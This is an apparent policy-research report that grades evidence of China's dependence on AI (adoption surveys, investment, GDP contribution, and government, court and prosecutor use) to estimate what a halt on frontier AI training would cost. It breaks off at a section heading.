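Estimates of use by individuals differ almost as widely. CNNIC counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, up from 17.7 per cent a year earlier. By mid-2026 its count had risen above 700 million, or more than 50 per cent of the population, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Microsoft's estimates for 2025 range from about 15 per cent to 16.3 per cent. The Wire China (2026), which reports the higher figure, describes it as the share of people who used a generative AI product during the year.

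Dividing the number of users by the reported percentage shows which group the percentage refers to. For December 2025, 602 million divided by 0.428 is about 1.4 billion, which is China's whole population, including people who never go online. As a share of China's 1.125 billion internet users, 602 million would be 53.5 per cent. A journalist who switched from one group to the other could report an increase of more than ten percentage points even if the number of users had not changed.

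CNNIC and Microsoft define a user in nearly the same way, since both require only one use within the period, but they measure use differently. CNNIC telephones randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, interviews residents aged six and over, and weights the answers to match official population statistics. Microsoft starts with data from its own products and adjusts them for market share, internet access and population.

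Microsoft's approach is badly suited to China, where people mostly use AI on their phones and through Chinese apps. CNNIC found that 99.6 per cent of internet users go online by phone, while only about a third use a desktop computer and slightly fewer use a laptop. Among generative AI users, 86 per cent use an app and 33.7 per cent use a website. The website users make up 14.4 per cent of the population, which is close to Microsoft's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, and some website users will have been on a phone, but it is roughly what one would expect if Microsoft detected few people other than those using computers.

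Both estimates have other problems. The Wire China points out that anyone can download and adapt open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and nobody can easily count the people who use the adapted versions. Chinese internet companies also build AI into their existing apps, so it is hard to tell who meant to use it. In a telephone survey, some people will not mention AI they did not notice, and others will count an assistant they once opened by mistake.

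CNNIC's rate is the better measure of how many people in China have tried generative AI, but it shows very little about how much they use it. CNNIC also reprints data on time spent from QuestMobile, a company that tracks app use. In December 2025, the average user of apps from internet and AI companies spent 143.2 minutes in them, or less than five minutes a day. Users of the assistants that phone makers install averaged 5.7 minutes, or about 11 seconds a day. These figures matter for the national target on smart devices because officials might measure it by ownership. Zhu Jiang and Zhang Wei report that Chinese firms shipped more than 100 million AI phones and computers in 2025, but many buyers may hardly use the AI.

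Students are the largest group of users, at 30.1 per cent, and another 14 per cent are retired or out of work. Manufacturing workers are only 1.3 per cent, or about 8 million people. The rate for industrial firms can still be high, because a firm counts as a user as soon as a few people in its offices use AI. In both surveys, 76 per cent of users said they used AI to get answers to questions. The share using it for work summaries, minutes and presentations rose from 32.5 to 36 per cent between December and mid-2026. Only 10.8 per cent of users in the December survey wrote or edited code with AI.

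Households would lose little in a basic halt. Their apps would still answer questions but would stop improving, and a shortage of chips might make them slower or more expensive.

The table grades these rates on the scale used for the plans.

| Rate | Group | Test of use | Who collected the data | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC: above 80% (July and December 2026) | "Key industries", not listed | Not stated | Not stated | Announced |
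| MIIT: above 30% (July and December 2026) | Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan | "Adoption", not defined | Not stated | In use, provisionally |
| IDC: 47.5% (mid-2025) | Industrial firms, sample not described | Deploying large models and agents | IDC | In use, among the firms asked |
| CNNIC: 42.8% (December 2025) | Whole population | Any use in six months | CNNIC, by telephone | In use |
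| Microsoft: 16.3% (2025) | Whole population | Any use in the period | Microsoft, from its products' data | In use, probably too low |

The NDRC's rate gets the lowest grade because the test for "in use" requires a defined group, and the rate doesn't have one. The rate certainly reflects some AI use, but it cannot show how much. None of the five reaches "relied on", since nobody asked what would happen if the AI stopped.

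### What firms gain, and what they could lose

A firm that gains little from AI will usually lose little without it, so surveys of what firms gain from AI are better evidence of dependence than adoption rates. But a firm that has dismissed its old staff or discarded its old procedures could lose more than it gained.

In Accenture's survey of 163 firms in seven industries, only 9 per cent, or about 15 firms, were gaining significant value from AI in productivity, revenue or profit. About 21 per cent could take AI beyond pilot projects, and a third had redesigned their organisation and ways of working around it. More firms had reorganised for AI than were gaining significant value from it, so some could face the cost of changing back without having benefited much.

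Even successful uses of AI can save little relative to a firm's size. Zhang Yushuo cites the appliance maker Midea as an exception. It ran more than 68 AI agents in 2024 and saved 160 million yuan, about 0.04 per cent of its revenue of 409.1 billion yuan. If every agent stopped and Midea had to spend that money again, the effect on its finances would be small. Another exception, the battery-equipment maker Lead Intelligent, uses AI to find defects with 99.7 per cent accuracy. It may rely on that system quite heavily, but the system would keep running under a halt on frontier training.

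The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a more recent survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong, covered just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44 per cent of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees. About 69 per cent of the firms were running pilots or extending them within single departments. Another 23 per cent had AI in regular operation with a measurable financial effect, including the 4 per cent (about four firms) that described AI as transforming the whole business.

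None of the executives had expected to lose money on AI, but 9 per cent of the projects did. Nearly half fell short of expectations and about one in ten exceeded them. These are large companies that can afford specialists and should be ahead of the typical Chinese firm, which makes the modest results more surprising. But Deloitte and Accenture both sell advice to companies that are struggling with AI, so they have a reason to find that many are. Deloitte's 23 per cent is higher than Accenture's 9 per cent, but this is not evidence of growth, because the two surveys asked different firms about different things.

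China is not unusual in having many organisations that use AI but few that profit much from it. China Innovation Watch cites a 2025 worldwide McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but only 6 per cent attributed more than 5 per cent of their profit to it.

### Tokens and agents in 2026

Both consultancies collected their data before the much stronger models of 2026 came out, so dependence may have deepened since. The most striking sign is the growth in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. China's daily total passed 30 trillion in June 2025, according to CNNIC. By July 2026, Wang put it at hundreds of trillions. IDC, which tracks business use separately, reported in a 2026 note on token budgets that Chinese firms' consumption had risen nearly twentyfold in a year.

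Most of these tokens must come from software that calls models automatically, such as coding tools, document processing and agents. Even if "hundreds of trillions" means only 200 trillion, that is more than 280,000 tokens a day for each of China's 700 million users, or about the length of two novels. Someone who spends five minutes a day in an app reads a tiny fraction of that. Some of the tokens may also come from abroad, where Chinese models are popular. According to Yicai Global, Chinese models took the top places in July on OpenRouter, an international service that connects software to many different models.

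Token counts are still a poor measure of dependence. An agent that rereads a long file at every step uses far more tokens than one that reads it once, but its work may be no better. Cheaper tokens also encourage waste. The growth in token use does show that firms are building AI into their software, which makes it harder to remove than a chatbot in a browser tab. A better measure of dependence would be how many of these automatic calls a business could skip for a week without customers complaining.

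At an NDRC briefing on 3 November, reported by National Business Daily, Wang described agents in finance, logistics and foreign trade that can review contracts, file customs and tax forms and assess insurance claims. Firms may well rely on agents for customs filing, since goods can't leave port without the paperwork. Wang did not say how many filings the agents handle or whether the firms still employ the clerks who used to do them. If the agents became unavailable, a firm that still had its clerks would face some overtime and a few late shipments, while one that no longer had them might need months to recover.

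Office agents still seem to have been marginal in the summer. In July Wang put visits to AI-native office agents at more than 20 million a month, about one visit for every 35 generative AI users in China, though the category may leave out agents inside ordinary office software. CNNIC also found that 13.9 per cent of employed internet users had work related to AI in December 2025, up 3.1 percentage points in six months, but "related" could mean anything from training models to occasionally consulting one.

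Most of this use depends on models that already exist. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that weak models are not the main reason factories struggle to adopt AI at scale. Yang pointed instead to factories' need for good data and very high reliability, the large differences between them, and costs. Similarly, half of the executives surveyed by Deloitte and HKU named organisation and culture as a barrier and 47 per cent named execution, while 39 per cent named technology.

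If Yang is right, Chinese manufacturers could keep finding new uses for AI for years during a halt, and would lose less from it than their enthusiasm suggests. They would still lose something, because stronger models might remove some of these obstacles. A more capable agent might cope with messy data or connect itself to an old factory system, work that now takes a team of engineers. Reliability also depends partly on how good the model is.

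### Robots are a separate count

The number of industrial robots in China doesn't show how much its industry depends on frontier AI, though articles about AI adoption often mention robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that about 2 million industrial robots were at work in China in 2024. Most are mechanical arms that weld, paint or move parts along paths that an engineer has programmed. They need no language model or connection to an AI laboratory. Some also have cameras and small models to guide them.

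Chinese manufacturers rely on these robots. If a car plant's welding robots stopped, production would stop too, and the plant could hardly replace them with human welders within a year. The robots might well count as hard to reverse on the four-grade scale, but they would add almost nothing to the losses from a halt, because a halt would not take them away.

Humanoid robots are more exposed because their makers hope to sell machines that can learn many different jobs, which depends on general-purpose AI getting better. Wei counted more than 400 humanoid models in December, but this count of designs doesn't show how many robots are doing useful work. Yicai Global reports that CNNIC expected output to pass 100,000 units in 2026. That would be about a twentieth of the number of industrial robots in 2024, and some of those humanoids will be in laboratories, showrooms and training centres. A halt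 would still allow robots for specific tasks, so these companies could sell narrower machines, though the companies' valuations would probably be lower.

Counts of smart factories also need careful reading. At the November briefing, Wang said that China had more than 56,000. China Daily's report on the same briefing gave a figure of more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories, where AI is widely used for quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. The larger number presumably includes basic-level factories, of which People's Daily Online had counted more than 30,000 in July. A basic smart factory may have sensors and good software but not much AI. The 10,000 figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how many factories use AI heavily. By comparison, MIIT's rate implies that about 150,000 manufacturers have adopted some AI.

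### How to grade a new figure

New adoption rates for China appear almost every month. These steps are enough to grade most of them:

1. Find out who collected the data and when. If no survey or register turns up, the grade is "announced", however official the speaker.
2. Identify the group, and check it by dividing the number of users by the rate.
3. Work out the least that a person or firm could do and still count. If that is ordinary work over a stated period, the grade is "in use".
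4. Look for evidence that would support a higher grade, such as an outage that cut output (for "relied on") or the loss of the old staff and procedures (for "hard to reverse").
5. Decide separately whether a halt would take the system away, or only its future improvements.

For example, IDC found that more than 60 per cent of leading Chinese firms had begun to bring generative AI into core processes such as research, customer service and marketing. IDC collected the data itself, so the finding passes the first step. But "leading" firms are a select group of unknown size, and a firm that has "begun" may have only a single trial under way. The grade is therefore "in use" at most, and only for those firms. IDC also found that more than 30 per cent of firms could not control their AI bills. This is stronger evidence of regular use, because a tool that charges by the token costs little when idle,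 but it doesn't show what the firms would lose without AI.

Inflated figures tend to share certain features. The speaker may not say which group the figure covers, as with Wang's "key industries", or may describe a group chosen for its success. CNNIC reports that AI has reached more than 70 per cent of business activities in China's "pioneer" factories, but the government selects these showpieces partly for their use of advanced technology. The reported growth may be faster than firms can normally reorganise, as with IDC's jump. Or the count may rise without anyone doing more work, as with tokens, product launches and shipments of AI phones.

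Some figures also change meaning as people repeat them. CNNIC reports that China's daily token use rose more than 300-fold in the eighteen months to June 2025. IDC reports a nearly 300-fold rise for the whole world in a single year. Both could be correct, but it is more likely that someone copied the number without the original country and dates. The only way to find out is to trace the figure back to whoever first counted the tokens.

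## Measure how much Chinese growth and investment rest on AI

In December 2026 Chinese state media put the country's "core AI industry" at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (Tian, Wright and Feng, 2026) puts China's 2025 GDP at about 140.2 trillion yuan, so the industry appears to make up 0.9 per cent of the economy. Its real share is smaller because the two figures measure different things.

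### What the 1.2 trillion yuan contains

Global Times describes the 1.2 trillion yuan as "market size", which usually means revenue. GDP counts value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. A company that imports chips for 80 yuan and sells them in a server for 100 adds 100 yuan to the industry's revenue but only 20 to China's GDP. If it bought the chips from a Chinese firm in the same industry, the two firms would have 180 yuan of revenue but at most 100 of value added.

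Estimates by Tian and colleagues at Rhodium Group, an American research firm, suggest what the official figure contains. They use data from MIIT and a research institute attached to it to put Chinese AI software at 792 billion yuan in 2025 and AI hardware and infrastructure at 408 billion. These add up to exactly 1.2 trillion, so the official figure that circulated in December 2026 was probably a year old, and about a third of it was equipment and data-centre spending. Rhodium Group's *Appendix* (2026) explains that the estimate does not deduct imported AI chips. If value added were a third to a half of revenue, core AI would account for 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP.

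Two larger figures are often cited beside this one. According to Yan's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the government expects "AI-related industries" to exceed 10 trillion yuan under the 2026–30 plan. Rhodium's measure of AI output and investment grew by 26 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, the core industry's 1.2 trillion yuan would grow to about 3.8 trillion by 2030, so most of the 10 trillion would have to come from outside the core industry, presumably from firms that sell products with AI in them. The plan's other target, for core digital industries to reach 12.5 per cent of GDP, does use value added, so it can be compared with GDP, but it covers far more than AI. In 2024 those industries' share of GDP was already about twelve times the core AI industry's apparent share.

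### Where the money is going in 2026

Investment is a better guide to the cost of a pause than industry size, because it shows who has committed money to AI's future. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, gives the most complete estimate, covering Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the three state telecoms operators, Huawei, two AI laboratories and four data-centre companies. Rhodium expects capital spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103 per cent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for the largest share of the 2026 increase.

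China usually invests about 40 per cent of its GDP, or roughly 56 trillion yuan a year based on 2025 GDP. The 932 billion yuan is therefore about 1.7 per cent of national investment. Rhodium itself estimates a share of 1.5 to 2 per cent even in 2027, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese digest of the report.

The credit-rating agency Moody's expects about the same for 2026 but less growth afterwards. It forecasts $140–165 billion in each of 2026 and 2027 (Caixin 2026), while Rhodium expects $193 billion in 2027. In the quarter to June, Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan, Tencent's was 52.8 billion and Baidu's was 11.4 billion. These totals can understate what companies have paid out. Rhodium found that Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments that quarter, which appeared in Tencent's operating cash flow instead of its capital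 spending.

The companies are paying for this from profits in other businesses, from banks and from shareholders. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion short in the first half of 2026. Huxiu reports that ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September. Chinese companies prefer bank loans to bonds partly because banks ask for less public disclosure and like data centres as collateral. State banks have also begun offering "token loans", based on a firm's use of computing power, but Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026) reports that these are worth only several million yuan per borrower.

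The laboratories have few assets to borrow against, so they sell shares. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together with DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, they raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of the year, compared with 9 billion in all of 2025.

State money has gone mainly into hardware. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47 per cent of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14 per cent. Private investors have supplied most of the money for models and applications. The largest public scheme is a plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres over five years, which officials were still discussing when Bloomberg reported it in June 2026. Trivium China (2026), a policy research firm, points out that officials had projected the same sum for data infrastructure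 in January 2025, so the 2 trillion yuan may not be new money.

| Flow | Period | Amount | Share of national investment in the same period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending by large firms | 2026, forecast | 932bn yuan | 1.7% | Rhodium Group |
| Capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | January–June 2026 | 208bn yuan | 0.7% | Rhodium Group |
| ByteDance's bank loan | September 2026 | about 200bn yuan | 0.4% of one year | Huxiu |
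| National data-centre plan | Reported June 2026 | about 400bn yuan a year | 0.7% | Trivium China |
| National AI fund | October 2026 | 60bn yuan in total | 0.1% of one year | Zhu |
| Share sales by four laboratories | January–August 2026 | 179bn yuan | 0.5% | Huxiu |
| Investment by AI chip designers and foundries | 2025 | 64bn yuan | 0.1% | Tian and colleagues |

The shares are calculated from a round figure of 56 trillion yuan a year. Adding the rows would count some money twice, because the loans and stock sales pay for some of the same data centres, and a laboratory may spend its investors' money on renting computers from Alibaba.

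On the four-grade scale this spending is "in use", because none of these figures shows what a delay would cost.

### AI's share of growth

Lu Zhe, chief economist at the brokerage Soochow Securities, estimates that AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to China's annual growth in 2025 and 2026. Yicai's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026) describes his two methods. The first adds up AI investment and allows for AI imports, which gives about 0.3 points for each year. The second multiplies the AI industry's growth by 2.07 to allow for its effects on other industries, which gives 0.4 points for 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026.

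Rhodium's data give a similar answer to the second method. AI output and investment grew by about 237 billion yuan a year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying that by 2.07 gives 491 billion yuan, or 0.36 per cent of GDP. This is probably too high, because it starts from revenue and, if 2.07 is an ordinary output multiplier, counts the same materials again each time one firm sells them to another. The safer figure is therefore 0.3 percentage points.

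Goldman Sachs forecast growth of 4.6 per cent for 2026 and expected AI's contribution to fade, according to TechNews' *高盛：AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速* (2026). On that forecast, AI would account for 7 to 11 per cent of the year's growth if Lu's range is right. Rhodium thinks official statistics overstate growth and estimates the true rate for 2026 at 1 to 2.5 per cent, The Standard reported. The same contribution from AI would then be 12 to 50 per cent of growth, because other sources would be adding much less.

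The estimate for exports is far larger. AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to nominal GDP growth in January to April 2026, up from 0.4 in 2025, according to a broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *AI出口拉动GDP 1.1pct 投资链迎升温* (2026). Lu puts these exports at 1.53 trillion yuan for the four months, 36.9 per cent more than a year earlier. The rise is about 414 billion yuan, or roughly 1 per cent of GDP over the period, so the note seems to have counted all of it without deducting imported parts.

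China imported $362 billion of chips and related components from January to July, 58 per cent more than a year before, according to the Bank of Finland's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices. The increase was about 127 billion yuan a month, while AI-related exports rose by about 103 billion a month. Not all the chips went into AI products, but much of the money from the export boom evidently goes to suppliers abroad.

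Exports still matter to a joint halt because foreign data centres are driving them. If American companies stopped building training clusters, they would buy fewer Chinese servers, circuit boards and power supplies. China could lose more growth from those lost orders than from halting work at its own laboratories, and its leaders would have little control over the size of that loss.

### Local governments and their computing centres

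Local governments provide about 80 per cent of the state support for Chinese industry, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Their income from land sales has fallen and is unlikely to recover soon, because property investment fell another 19 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, as Axios reported in *The global stakes of China's slowdown* (2026). That makes cities keener to find another industry to tax.

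Local leaders also have personal reasons to back AI. Their superiors assess them on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability, according to what Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard at a Shanghai AI conference (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). An AI project helps with at least business and tax growth and innovation, though a data centre needs few staff once it is built. Cities short of cash offer AI firms office space, some computing power and meetings with provincial leaders. For data centres, regional governments also provide land, green electricity, quick approvals and tax breaks, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Much of this support never appears in a budget, so the published totals miss part of what local governments have committed.

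The debt is easier to see. Huxiu reports that 54.3 per cent of the computing-centre projects begun in the first half of 2026 involved leasing. Typically, an operator sells its chips to a leasing company for cash and then rents them back. One Sichuan company that financed its chips this way went bankrupt, which left 15 leasing companies with losses in the second quarter. This case is close to the "relied on" test for future progress, though it was an ordinary business failure and not the result of a halt. Lenders can usually find a buyer for a repossessed building, but it is much harder to predict what a rack of AI chips will be worth in three years. These figures do not separate local governments' own companies from private borrowers, so they do not show how much of the loss would fall on public finances.

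Some of the centres have been idle or barely used. The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) described a glut of government-backed AI data centres. Officials had tacitly told many of them to favour Chinese chips, and engineers found it difficult to link chips of different brands into large clusters. In November 2026 an official Communist Party publication was still warning about data centres built without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). The State Council had already listed wasteful AI investment among the risks in the AI+ Opinions, as Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* noted at the time.

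China has idle computing centres while its largest companies cannot get enough chips, because computing power isn't interchangeable. A laboratory that needs tens of thousands of fast, well-connected chips cannot use a few hundred slow ones in a remote county. The county may have built its centre because officials wanted a project, even though no customer was waiting for it.

Someone has committed money to an idle centre, but nobody relies on its output. If it closed, the lender would lose money, but no factory would slow down or patient wait longer. It should also add very little to pause cost, which compares a halt with what would have happened anyway. A centre heading for default in 2027, for example, would default with or without an agreement. The exception is a centre that could have filled up later as better models attracted customers. Local officials would no doubt claim that their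 own centre was an exception, so that they could blame the halt for its failure.

### What a halt would strand

Chinese companies do not usually publish how they divide their computing power between training and running models. The split can also change after the money is spent. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the company could use its new infrastructure both to train new generations of models and to generate tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. If a third of the 932 billion yuan were for training, a halt would threaten about 310 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of national investment; if half were, the figure would be 466 billion. Companies could use some of the training machines to serve customers instead, so the loss after a year of adjustment would be smaller.

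Less of the training hardware may be in China than these sums imply. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips, accessed through partners abroad. A halt would end the rent on those chips, which would save Chinese firms money and leave equipment idle in places such as Malaysia. But *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips overseas. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). As training moves to China, Chinese chipmakers and the state funds behind them will have more to lose from a halt. American export controls may therefore both slow Chinese AI and make a halt more expensive for China.

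A halt would hit the laboratories hardest relative to their size. Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million. Its investors accept this because they expect much better products later. By August 2026, investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion, about 50 times its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts). They valued DeepSeek at around $80 billion, 163 times its revenue of about $0.5 billion. If both companies became worthless, the paper loss would equal about 0.6 per cent of China's annual GDP. It would fall mostly on founders and private investors, although the state owns part of DeepSeek.

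Chinese share prices have recently fallen further than that. The STAR 50, Shanghai's index of technology companies, lost 43 per cent between late July and November 2026, Stan reports, and Beijing did not change its AI policy. But falling share prices make it harder for laboratories to raise money, and Rhodium expects further expansion to depend on the stock market. A long slump could shrink frontier AI development before any agreement did, so that a halt would strand less investment.

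Much of the rest would keep earning money during a halt. Tencent's advertising revenue rose by 22 per cent to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter, which the company attributes partly to better AI, and a halt would not affect that system. AI phones, cars and single-purpose robots could stay on sale. Memory chip makers are more exposed. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, made a profit of 33 billion yuan on revenue of 50.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin (2026). Factories and phone makers would still need its chips, but the current price reflects a worldwide rush to build AI servers, so a halt could remove most of CXMT's profit even if all its production lines stayed open.

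Selling access to models has earned little so far. Chinese models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 per cent of the year's spending on infrastructure. Alibaba's AI applications lost 14 billion yuan in the second quarter on revenue of 3 billion. A joint halt would bring companies in this position some relief, because they could stop paying for the next model without falling behind a rival. Tencent or Alibaba might therefore lobby against a halt less fiercely than their spending suggests. Moonshot would probably fight it, because it has no advertising business or online shop to fall back on.

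### Ageing and the property slump

The argument that Beijing needs AI too much to give it up starts with population. About 22 per cent of Chinese people are over 60, and Trivium China expects 32.5 per cent by 2035. The number of working-age adults is falling, so growth has to come from higher output per worker. The leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 per cent until 2035, and the NDRC describes AI as a "core engine" for raising that output.

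Housing and construction used to supply much of China's growth. Rhodium estimates that property and residential construction shrank from 21.1 trillion yuan in 2023 to 15.5 trillion in 2025. AI output and investment grew by 0.47 trillion yuan over the same period, about a twelfth of what property lost. Total investment fell by nearly 7 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, which makes any growing sector politically valuable. Rhodium expects AI spending to rise by about 0.47 trillion yuan this year, enough to offset a fall of roughly 0.8 per cent in national investment.

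But these numbers also show that AI is not holding the economy up. China has lived through a property slump many times larger than the whole AI industry, and Beijing can raise sums of this size when it wants to. In October 2025, state policy banks put 500 billion yuan into infrastructure, and local governments got permission to issue another 200 billion in bonds. Trivium China's *China set for permanently slower investment growth* (2026) notes that investment still failed to recover. A similar package could keep many data-centre builders in work during a halt, even if it did little for growth.

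Jobs in China also depend less on AI than on property. Property and construction employed 87 million people in 2023. Tian and colleagues found that the median listed cement maker employed 20,174 people and the median listed chip company 830. Nomura's chief China economist says in Yicai Global's *AI Drives Economic Growth But Its Impact Is Limited* that the benefits of AI are concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which have at most 7 per cent of the population. A halt would hurt these rich cities, which have other industries, far more than the provinces hit hardest by the property slump.

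The stronger argument that China depends on AI is based on what AI might add to the economy later. Lu cites foreign estimates that by 2035 AI will make China's potential growth 3.5 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. This is hard to believe as a yearly growth rate, and the original estimate may have been that GDP would be 3.5 per cent larger. Even that would be worth about 4.9 trillion yuan a year at the economy's present size, more than five times this year's AI investment. China's leaders could easily give expected gains like these more weight than the loss of every data centre left idle by a halt.

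A halt would take away only the gains that need stronger models. Offices and factories could go on raising productivity with existing AI, but a robot that can safely lift, wash and feed a frail elderly person probably needs better general-purpose AI than anyone has now. China's population will age over decades, so a halt of three or four years would delay such robots, but China could still plan on having them. If the halt had no expiry date, Beijing would need to find another answer to its shrinking workforce.

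## Measure how far Chinese government offices rely on AI

Spending is a poor guide to how far Chinese government offices depend on AI, because an office can come to depend on it without spending much. In 2026 an official in Miyun, a district of Beijing, paid just over 20 yuan (about $3) for access to a large model and used it to write a flood-control program in about a month. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) reports that the program covers rainfall, disaster risk points and the relocation of residents. If Miyun now directs evacuations with the program, a failure during a storm could endanger residents. Losing the model would matter less, because it only wrote the code, which should still work without it. It is more useful to ask what each system does and what the staff would do without it.

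### The rush to install DeepSeek

Local governments were using large models well before 2025. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed, many of them to detect social disturbances early. The rush to adopt them began after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By 10 February, Shenzhen had the full version running on its government cloud, according to Shenzhen Government Online. *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (The Star, 2025) reports that Zhengzhou's Party chief urged senior officials to use such models for analysis and decisions.

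By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek, according to Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Guiyang used the model for a chatbot, its public hotline and emergency dispatch. Beijing used it to advise people registering a business.

"Fully deployed" may often have meant little more than that an office had installed a new server. Many offices bought an "all-in-one machine", a server that comes with DeepSeek already installed. Erica Zhao, a reporter at the Chinese trade outlet Leiphone, asked many people in that business about repeat orders. Only one leading supplier had any, and those were for two machines for a research institute. Enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten since April. Jeffrey Ding, who translated the article in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow,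 and Slow*, concludes that the first buyers, state firms and local governments, wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. Deploying such a model could cost millions of yuan, according to China Daily (2025).

Weak sales after a few months don't prove that the machines were idle. An office with one working machine may not need a second so soon, and a city that runs DeepSeek on its cloud, as Shenzhen does, would not appear in these sales. But the lack of repeat orders suggests that few buyers had found enough work for the first machine. Most of the 72 deployments therefore rate only as "announced". Those with a named service the public could use, such as Guiyang's hotline, rate as "in use".

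### Paperwork and public enquiries

To limit the waste, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) in October 2025. The two agencies suggested thirteen uses, from answering questions and drafting documents to predicting disasters, but limited the models to a "supportive" role. They told offices to avoid "digital formalism", which includes forced or ineffective use and duplicate systems, and to consider safeguards such as manual review of the models' output. They also said that county governments should, in principle, share the models of the government above them. Sharing saves money, but one failure in a provincial data centre could affect every county it serves at once.

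Government use of AI was still limited two months later. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a study of AI agents in government, found scattered trials and too little use at scale. This finding is more believable because several companies that sell government software helped with the study, and they would presumably have preferred a more positive result. One of the better examples was an assistant in Guangzhou's Huangpu district that covers more than 2,000 services from 37 departments.

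Evidence of regular use is better for 2026, especially in tax offices. In Zhaoqing, a city in Guangdong, a chatbot called Yueyue answers basic questions and passes complicated ones to staff. By early July it was handling more than 92 per cent of consultations automatically, according to China Daily's *China taps AI for tax system modernization drive* (2026). If Yueyue stopped and everyone turned to the staff, the staff would face more than twelve times as many enquiries. Their workload would grow by less than that, because the easy questions take less time and some taxpayers would look up the answers themselves. China Daily gives no staffing figures. If the tax bureau has kept its staff, it could probably manage with longer queues, but if it has let them go, it would have to hire and train replacements.

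Other offices have given AI more routine tasks. People's Daily's *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (2026) reported that in August Guangdong launched AI tools for public employees that are supposed to carry out tasks as well as chat. Statistics officials in Jiangsu built their own software to proofread and format documents, partly to rely less on outside technology firms, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). The software runs on their own servers, so a basic halt would hardly affect it. If it failed, they could proofread by hand again, which is tedious but doesn't require a skill they have lost.

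### Courts and prosecutors

In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told every Chinese court to develop an AI system by 2025, but insisted that AI would never make rulings. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. The researchers work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and the Human Rights Foundation funded their research. They were looking for threats to human rights, so they had less reason to notice systems that nobody uses, but they rely heavily on Chinese tenders and official statements.

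Shenzhen's courts have a system that covers 85 steps of a trial and drafts judgments for the judge to confirm, so far only in civil and commercial cases. In Shanghai, the voice-recognition company iFlyTek built the 206 System, which combines records from police, prosecutors and courts, checks evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Shanghai's prosecutors also use a case-handling system, and added DeepSeek to it in March 2025. If that system recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. This extra work makes the AI harder to ignore than the word "supportive" suggests, and prosecutors who rarely disagree with it may get out of practice at judging cases alone.

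They could still go back to the old method, but the work would take longer. In Anhui, another iFlyTek system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing thefts, assaults and driving offences by 50 to 70 per cent. Without it, the reviews would take two to three times as long, and China already has case backlogs and too few well-trained lawyers. The effect nationwide would probably be smaller. By October 2024 iFlyTek's large model was in 89 judicial bodies, but only 28 of them were courts, and China has more than 3,000 courts. Other companies also supply AI to courts, however.

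### Streets, police, censors and storms

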